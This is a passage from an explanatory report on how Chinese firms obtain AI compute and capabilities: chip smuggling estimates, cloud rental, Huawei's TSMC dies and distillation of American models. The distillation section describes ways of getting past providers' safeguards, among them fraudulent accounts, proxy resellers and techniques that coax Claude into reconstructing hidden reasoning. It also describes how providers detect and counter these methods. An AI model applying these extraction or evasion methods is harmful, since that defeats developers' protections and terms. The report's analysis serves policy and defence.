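Epoch averages the draws from the two simulations, giving the diversion path more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The result has a median of 660,000 H100e and a lower bound of 290,000, which is higher than the lower bound of either path alone. Averaging narrows the interval because an unusually low draw from one simulation is usually paired with an ordinary draw from the other. This is reasonable if the errors in the two paths are independent. But if the same few newsrooms misjudged the whole trade, both paths are wrong in the same direction and the interval should be wider.

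Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but "very likely" would have been a better description. Its simulation gives roughly a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, and without Megaspeed the known allegations add up to only about 171,000. The case for the weaker wording is stronger now that Nvidia says it has found the missing chips.

Epoch estimates that China bought legally or made itself about 1.2 million H100e of chips. If the median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled is right, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the compute located in China. The share is about a fifth at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end. Worldwide, 660,000 H100e was about 3% of all AI compute, comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time.

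### Two earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first of these estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median estimate is about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model includes both shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and real cloud providers, set up as fronts, that buy large lots directly from server makers and send part of them on. American officials now suspect Megaspeed of operating very much like these cloud providers.

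CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. The researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can easily list chips they only hope to obtain. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would have made up 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

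*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes the CNAS figure for 2024, counts each chip as one H100e, and adds 312,000 H100e from its own simulation for 2025. The total is 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch converts the CNAS figure to only 103,000 H100e, because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s. With that conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

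| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch's H100e total for the two years is about 54% higher because it counts 28% more chips and assumes newer ones, which are about a fifth more powerful on average. Epoch estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for the two years and equates it to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

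The three results share sources, so they do not independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch took its range of vendors for 2024 and most of its range for sales per vendor from CNAS, and all three groups drew on much the same newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk's and Epoch's figures for 2025 also both depend heavily on the Super Micro charges. News of the charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for the year from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, so another large indictment or an acquittal could change it by a similar amount.

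In another independent check by ChinaTalk, a colleague who had not seen the supply-side count estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. Both figures came to roughly 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips are only about a sixth of that total, and the largest part, compute that Chinese companies use remotely, has a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Setting the smuggled amount to zero or doubling it would change the total by less than the width of that range, so the agreement between the two figures is very little evidence of how much compute was smuggled.

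### Customs records

Trade statistics offer evidence independent of prosecutors and reporters. Trading partners each record the goods that pass between them, and analysts can compare the two sets of records, known as mirror data. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, calls this gap consistent with smuggling.

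The direction of the gap makes sense because an exporter in Malaysia has to deceive customs there, or at least keep the goods out of its records, whereas an importer in China breaks no Chinese law by reselling the chips and has less reason to lie. In October 2026 Malaysian officials seized 30 servers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, on their way from one Asian country to another. According to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), they had been declared as electric components. If such a shipment had gone on to China, Chinese records might have shown servers where Malaysian records showed components or no shipment at all.

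Lawful trade can also produce a gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know about. If a server is built in Malaysia and sold through a dealer in Singapore, China can therefore record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor, Malaysia, since 2023, and that Super Micro's plant there, which began shipping in late 2024, can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Goods passing lawfully through Malaysia may also be missing from its export figures. Import values include freight and insurance, but that usually adds only a few percent, far too little to explain a sixfold difference.

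The word "server" doesn't show whether a machine contains AI chips. Many don't, and China can legally buy those from anyone. Malaysia's imports of AI hardware were certainly rising sharply. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. But Malaysia was building large data centers at the time, and legitimate operators would have caused the same increase.

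If the entire $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, at the same price per unit of compute as in Epoch's entry for Super Micro, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median of 660,000. That is consistent with Epoch's estimate, as one smuggling route among several, but it is also consistent with a far smaller total. The gap makes a very low total less plausible but does little to show whether the true figure is closer to 400,000 or a million. Adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 could count the same servers twice.

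### Procurement records

C4ADS, an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, looked for individual purchases (C4ADS, 2026). It found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in the contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

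Such purchases can look ordinary in the contracts. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes buyers including the chips in large orders for many products, which small regional resellers then filled. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, though it had not yet awarded that contract. Chips bought in 2025 may have entered China earlier. Nvidia could lawfully sell A100s there until October 2022 and A800s for another year, so some resellers may have been clearing old stock.

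The shipment data are more suspicious. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, two Hong Kong companies did most of the importing, and one of them traded $8.7 million worth in one day in March 2025, shortly before new American controls. Some expensive shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and some had round import values.

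At about $30,000 a chip, the contracts and shipments C4ADS found add up to roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch's count. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and they surely do, since it counted only chips named in a document. But the study doesn't show whether the true volume is a hundred or several thousand times larger.

Procurement records are more useful for identifying buyers, whom American prosecutors have mostly not named. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found 374 companies involved in supplying or buying restricted Nvidia chips, among them military units and defense universities. Some notices listed the Nvidia product and appeared on the military's own procurement channels. The records are good evidence that the Chinese military obtains these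 chips, but they do not show what fraction of the chips it gets.

### A higher claim

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China, excluding chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. SemiAnalysis has not published the number or types of chips, so others have had to guess. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides the total by the rated power of a single chip and gets 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s.

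That division leaves out the processors, fans and networking that share a server with the chips. An H100 server uses 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so if the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, it supports only about 1.15 million chips. The total could therefore be anywhere from 1.15 million H100e, which is well inside Epoch's interval, to about 3.75 million if the chips are all B200s and the power figure covers only the chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate also includes most of another year of smuggling, since Epoch's stops at the end of 2025.

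## Can compute be obtained without smuggling chips?

A Chinese company can use advanced American chips without bringing them into China by renting them remotely in a data center abroad. It can also have another firm order chips for it from a foreign factory that would refuse its own order. Renting alone has probably supplied more compute than smuggling. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated rented compute at about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips, though the ranges of the two estimates overlap a good deal.

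### What the law allowed

American export law was written to cover goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not count cloud services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) explains. The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, traces this to the mid-2000s, when Commerce Department lawyers decided the department had no authority over computing services.

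The October 2023 rules did restrict buying chips, and they covered Chinese companies wherever they took delivery. Exporters had reason to doubt that this coverage still applied after May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped a broader Biden-era framework. The Bureau confirmed that it did in guidance on May 31, 2026, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) summarize. But data centers could keep using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

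The distinction between owning and renting chips had odd results. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the Bureau returned every application without action. Under the rules as the Bureau then applied them, a Malaysian operator could have bought the same chips and rented them to ByteDance.

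The Bureau now says that some of this was illegal all along. The 2023 rules required a license for chips going to a third country "for an entity" based in China, and the Bureau now interprets that to cover a data center whose main users are Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim, with some justification, since the Bureau's own published advice had suggested the opposite. If this interpretation stands, operators who thought they were using a loophole were breaking the law.

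Neither the old rules nor the new ones cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese firm can therefore still rent chips in Virginia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate rental in the United States and abroad.

### What Chinese companies have rented

The documented deals range from a few thousand chips to about a hundred thousand. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and that a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100s per chip, the two deals provided about 5,750 and 37,500 H100e.

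Tan says that INF Tech had orders of magnitude fewer chips than it would need to train a new frontier model. That seems a little overstated. On the assumptions used earlier, INF Tech's chips would deliver about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or a seventeenth as much as the cluster of 100,000 H100s.

Tencent also reportedly had a five-year lease on 100,000 chips from Oracle, which canceled it in early November 2026 after American officials raised concerns. According to Fedasiuk, the White House has stated that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand with GB300s, a late type of Blackwell chip. This is a government's assessment, but there is also technical evidence that Chinese laboratories more generally have used Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories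 show signs of Blackwell use. Those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Using Epoch's data, ChinaTalk counts the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s added between January and October 2026 at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam.

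The total amount of compute that Chinese firms rent is uncertain because cloud providers don't publish it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracts chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that don't rent them out, and chips reserved for American frontier laboratories. That leaves about 9 million that Chinese customers could conceivably have rented. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

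By November 2026, ChinaTalk had used a newer model to estimate that rental makes up about a fifth of China's compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected 24% for the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's estimate rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, when it counts only clusters suitable for training the most advanced models.

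The delay in communicating with a data center abroad isn't much of an obstacle to large training runs on rented chips, though in April ChinaTalk cited it as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies could do them. The chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with one another, and it matters little if progress reports reach an engineer in Shanghai a fraction of a second late. Moving the training data isn't much of an obstacle either. According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, engineers from one Chinese company reportedly carried 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia to develop models on American-made chips and later take the models back to China.

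### Who is the customer?

A cloud provider may not know whom it serves. One company can own the building, another the servers, and a third can resell the computing time to a firm registered a month ago. The building's owner knows how much electricity its tenant uses, and the servers' owner has an account name and a payment. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, though Tan notes that they could.

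The Biden administration proposed identity checks for cloud customers in January 2024, under the banking term "know your customer." The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, gave the reason in a quote in GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars*, saying that export-controlled chips were also in American cloud data centers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes the basic scheme, in which providers verify who is using their machines and report it to federal authorities. To do this properly, a provider would collect registration papers, trace ownership up to the ultimate parent company, check the names against the Entity List, and add up what related customers rent.

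The November 2026 rule makes chip sellers do part of this work. Before supplying a foreign data center, the seller has to obtain the center's checks on its own customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, and be able to show them to the Bureau. The sale needs a license if Chinese companies will have access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute there. If a data center refuses to answer, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, which would otherwise have been an easy way around it.

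Tan lists three ways to defeat such checks: spreading the work over several clusters, renting through shell companies, and using virtual private networks to hide where a user logs in. Shell companies look like the most serious. Hiding a user's location doesn't defeat a check on ownership, and a customer that hides its Chinese parent has little need to spread its work over several clusters, because none of its compute counts toward the limit.

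The check fails where the provider has to rely on customers to say who owns them. Fedasiuk suggests that Brazil may be on the new rule's list of five countries partly because it has less strict rules on disclosing who operates a business. Under such rules, a shell company can submit genuine documents that name a local director but not the real owner.

Large rentals are harder to disguise because the renter may have to explain where the money came from. At the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese deal, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would cost about $184 million, and a provider could reasonably ask how a new firm with no products got that much. The most convincing front is a real cloud company with some real local clients, because it has an ordinary reason to want thousands of chips. American and Singaporean investigators are trying to establish whether Megaspeed was such a front.

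Fedasiuk thinks the checks need not cost much, since companies should already know roughly who they deal with. Tan expects the checks to raise providers' costs and notes that hardware exports alone already stretch the Bureau. Both may be right. Collecting a name and address costs little and will identify a Chinese company that isn't hiding, but finding the owner behind a nominee director requires an investigator.

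### Huawei's order at TSMC

TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry, a company that manufactures chips from its customers' designs. Since 2020, American rules have barred it from making advanced chips for Huawei. The rules apply to its factories in Taiwan because it uses American technology. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-hardware company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

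In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and tightened the checks that foundries and packaging firms must make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise, for instance through an approved designer or packager. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

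By then Huawei had its stock of TSMC dies, which Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. A 910B takes one die and a 910C takes two, so the 2025 chips needed about 1.46 million dies and the 2024 chips between 0.5 and 0.8 million. The TSMC dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip shipped in both years, with more than half a million left over to allow for defects. The Chinese foundry SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, but Patel and colleagues judge that output would have been much lower without the TSMC stock.

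ChinaTalk lists about 700,000 H100e of Ascend chips as "homegrown" Chinese compute, but a large part of this may depend on silicon from Taiwan. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, 2.9 million dies would make enough 910Cs to provide about 1.1 million H100e, well above Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. The comparison is generous to Huawei because it assumes that the company's chips perform to specification, which is uncertain.

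Each Ascend chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms stockpiled largely legally. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. But they found that a memory shortage was already limiting Ascend production in 2025, and they expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year, some months before the TSMC dies. Epoch AI also finds that memory is the tightest limit, and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

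Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. The November 2026 rule removed ways for foundries to clear Chinese designs without a license. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung have since paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

### Traces and off switches

| | Smuggling | Remote rental | Factory order through an intermediary |
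|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Export without a license is a crime under US law | Mostly treated as lawful until November 2026; larger arrangements now need a license | Forbidden if the real customer is Huawei |
| Trace | Invoices, customs entries, chips missing from a site | Contracts, payments and login records, held by the provider | The design file, and the die itself |
| Cutting access off | The seller can refuse support, but the chips keep working | The provider can close the account | The foundry can refuse the next order, but cannot recall dies |

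The die is the hardest of these traces to remove. A smuggler can peel off a serial number, but Huawei could not sell its chips without giving someone the chance to open one and examine the die. Rental leaves fuller records than the other two methods, but the provider holds them, and an outsider needs a subpoena or the provider's cooperation to see them.

Rental is the only one of the three routes in which the supplier keeps control of the chips. Oracle could cancel Tencent's lease, but nobody can switch off the dies in Huawei's warehouses. However, a customer that has finished training a model can download the weights before the provider closes the account.

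### Should rental be allowed?

Perhaps the best argument for letting Chinese companies rent compute is that Washington could later cut them off. Tan says it could do so quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once, so acting early would give up leverage for a small gain. A cutoff could also bring retaliation. When the United States extended its export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths.

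A lot of money is also at stake. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. In Malaysia, data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against limits on rental, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. One version of that argument, that foreign data centers would turn to Chinese chips, is not very persuasive for now because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export.

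In practice, visibility has been the weakest part of the case for rental. American intelligence agencies can collect information on foreign customers from US cloud providers, and might learn from it what Chinese developers are doing. But Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in other countries for this reason. The providers haven't published even the total they rent to China, so rental has made Chinese compute harder for anyone outside the intelligence agencies to count.

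Opponents of rental point out that it undoes the chip controls. A Chinese customer cannot buy a Blackwell, and H200 licenses are reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, but King notes that no cap applied to renting either chip. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of China's rented compute that the new rule stops puts China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028.

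That estimate depends on customers not finding another way to get compute, and some had tried to secure it ahead of the rule. Tan describes Chinese customers reserving Southeast Asian capacity on contracts of five to seven years, and Reuters reported four days before the rule appeared that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve more.

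## How are models copied or stolen?

A developer with smuggled or rented chips still has to build a model, but it can save much of that work by taking from a model someone else has built. The simplest way is to use that model without permission. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, does not sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so customers there have to pose as someone else to use Claude. They can get answers only until the account closes.

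A customer who trains another model on the original model's answers, a method called distillation, keeps the new model after the account closes. The new model imitates the original and is probably strongest in the skills the customer asked about. Someone who steals the weights gets the original model with all its abilities. The thief can use it without the provider watching and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but still needs chips to run it and doesn't get later versions.

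One customer can both use and distill a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of silently forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Forwarding requests this way is use under a false identity, but Moonshot also allegedly distilled Claude by saving some of the exchanges to train its own models.

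### From query to trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on good sample answers. In a third stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts hard problems and gets a reward when a checker accepts its solution.

Distillation is easiest to follow in the fine-tuning stage. A developer collects, say, 100,000 programming problems, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), throws out the wrong answers, and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. For a problem x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces

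loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. The loss would be zero if the student were certain of every one. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it did not write. An outside customer usually sees only the text, so it learns less from each answer.

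The formula also shows why distillers want reasoning traces, the long working that a model writes before it answers. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 204, a student trained on the answer alone has only a token or two to imitate and sees no method. A trace may run to thousands of tokens, and the student trains on every step, including those where the teacher corrected a mistake.

Many American developers therefore hide their models' reasoning traces. Claude shows a summary and returns a coded reference in place of the full reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session. Another laboratory allegedly sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract the reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

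The teacher can help in other stages too. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes laboratories using American models to invent training tasks, clean data, and grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The teacher's grading matters most where correctness is hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite takes a capable model.

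### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which produced over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. The company's September report added four more laboratories and much larger numbers.

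| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April |
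| SenseTime | – | No count given; bought transcripts from data vendors |

Some of the increase may come from better detection. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure is five times as large, and the two periods overlap by two months. Either the traffic jumped in July or Anthropic later linked many more accounts to Alibaba.

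The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a laboratory gained. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says each laboratory's share would exceed, by orders of magnitude, the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model. But even an equal split would make each share only about 8 to 21 times as large. The split was unequal, and at Lambert's average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 set.

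Anthropic says it made the attributions with high confidence, using network addresses, the data attached to requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's public release schedule, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

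These claims are specific enough that the companies could try to rebut them, but Anthropic describes its evidence without publishing it. For a network of fake dating apps, the same September report lists web domains and a server address that outsiders can look up, but it gives no such list for the distillation cases. Anthropic could have good reasons to withhold the evidence, such as protecting customers' privacy and not teaching distillers what to hide. Still, it competes with these laboratories and campaigns for chip controls, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

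### The government's advisory

Some confirmation came on September 8, 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." This is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the extraction, and it resembles the apparent tolerance of chip smuggling. The agencies do not explain how they reached this judgment.

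The advisory lists which models each company allegedly distilled and for which skills, but doesn't include the supporting evidence, such as intercepts or account records. Some entries look wrong. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The names R1 and V3 might cover later updates, but both American models still came out after the stated period. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The main accusation may still be true, but these errors are a reason not to rely on the details.

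The agencies also infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of these companies' development. This inference is weak because the campaigns involved billions of tokens, while pre-training uses trillions. The claim therefore depends on how valuable those tokens were, which the advisory doesn't measure.

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By September 30 OpenAI had itself accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

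Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts designed to expose hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but was unsure whether all the users were connected. It said nobody had broken into its systems. The campaign began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so most of what it took probably came too late for that model, though it could have helped a later one.

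The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes Chinese papers published from 2024 to 2026 on distilling the reasoning of leading models. Some deal with avoiding detection, and many of their writers have ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The papers show interest and skill, but they don't show what the six companies did.

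### Spotting a distiller

A single distillation request can look like any other, so providers look for patterns. CNAS sorts these by what the customer asks, who the customer claims to be, where the traffic comes from, and how the account behaves over time. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the advisory, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. OpenAI also watches for customers who have its models score answers or produce synthetic data in bulk, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*.

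Flagging accounts by volume alone would catch too many honest customers. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of at most about 860 per account. A company's automated coding tools could easily match that rate, which is about one request every 100 seconds around the clock. A stronger sign of copying is hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts sending variations of the same prompt.

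Distillers hide these patterns behind proxy services known as transfer stations, which resell access to American models to people who cannot buy it directly. The operators open accounts with false names and stolen cards, or use credentials stolen from companies. They mix distillation with other customers' everyday questions. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The business is large and fairly open. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had made over 50,000 sales, and that another service budgets for banned accounts.

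No single company sees all the traffic. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the developer. Routing services can split the requests from one campaign among several providers. Companies could share warning signs, but CNAS reports that companies are unsure whether this is allowed under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits disclosure of customers' data.

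A provider can close an account it suspects, but another usually opens. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly switched to a second. The agencies recommend degrading the responses without telling the customer, through measures such as shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and a weaker model. This spoils the stolen data, but it would also harm legitimate customers suspected by mistake, who would not know to complain. An identity check seems the better first step, because an honest customer can pass it. Anthropic now requires one from some suspicious accounts and bans those that fail.

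These defenses work poorly against transcripts bought from others. SenseTime allegedly bought conversations that intermediaries had logged while real people used Claude. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of using a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Because the prompts come from real users, they show no sign of distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) calls this route hard to stop. The provider's best chance of stopping it is to find the reseller.

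### China's answer

China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations baseless. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies distill Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, adds that the advisory provided no evidence. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

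The ministry is right about the method. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines could do this legally and without a false name. The American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and forbidden use, and the ministry's statement hardly addresses the accounts. The ministry does call the geographic limits in American user agreements unfair, but that is an argument for changing the terms rather than evading them.

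Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American developers making these complaints themselves face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. If Kimi did learn from Claude, some of what it learned may have passed lawfully into Inkling.

### How much does distillation explain?

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much distillation improved a leading Chinese model. CNAS says this would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. No outsider has the model or the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that capable companies in a fierce market would not put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is reasonable, but distillation could be worthwhile because it saves money,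 even if it adds little ability. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), whose laboratory, Zyphra, also distills, suspects that Chinese developers do it mainly because paying human experts for similar data is slow and far more expensive.

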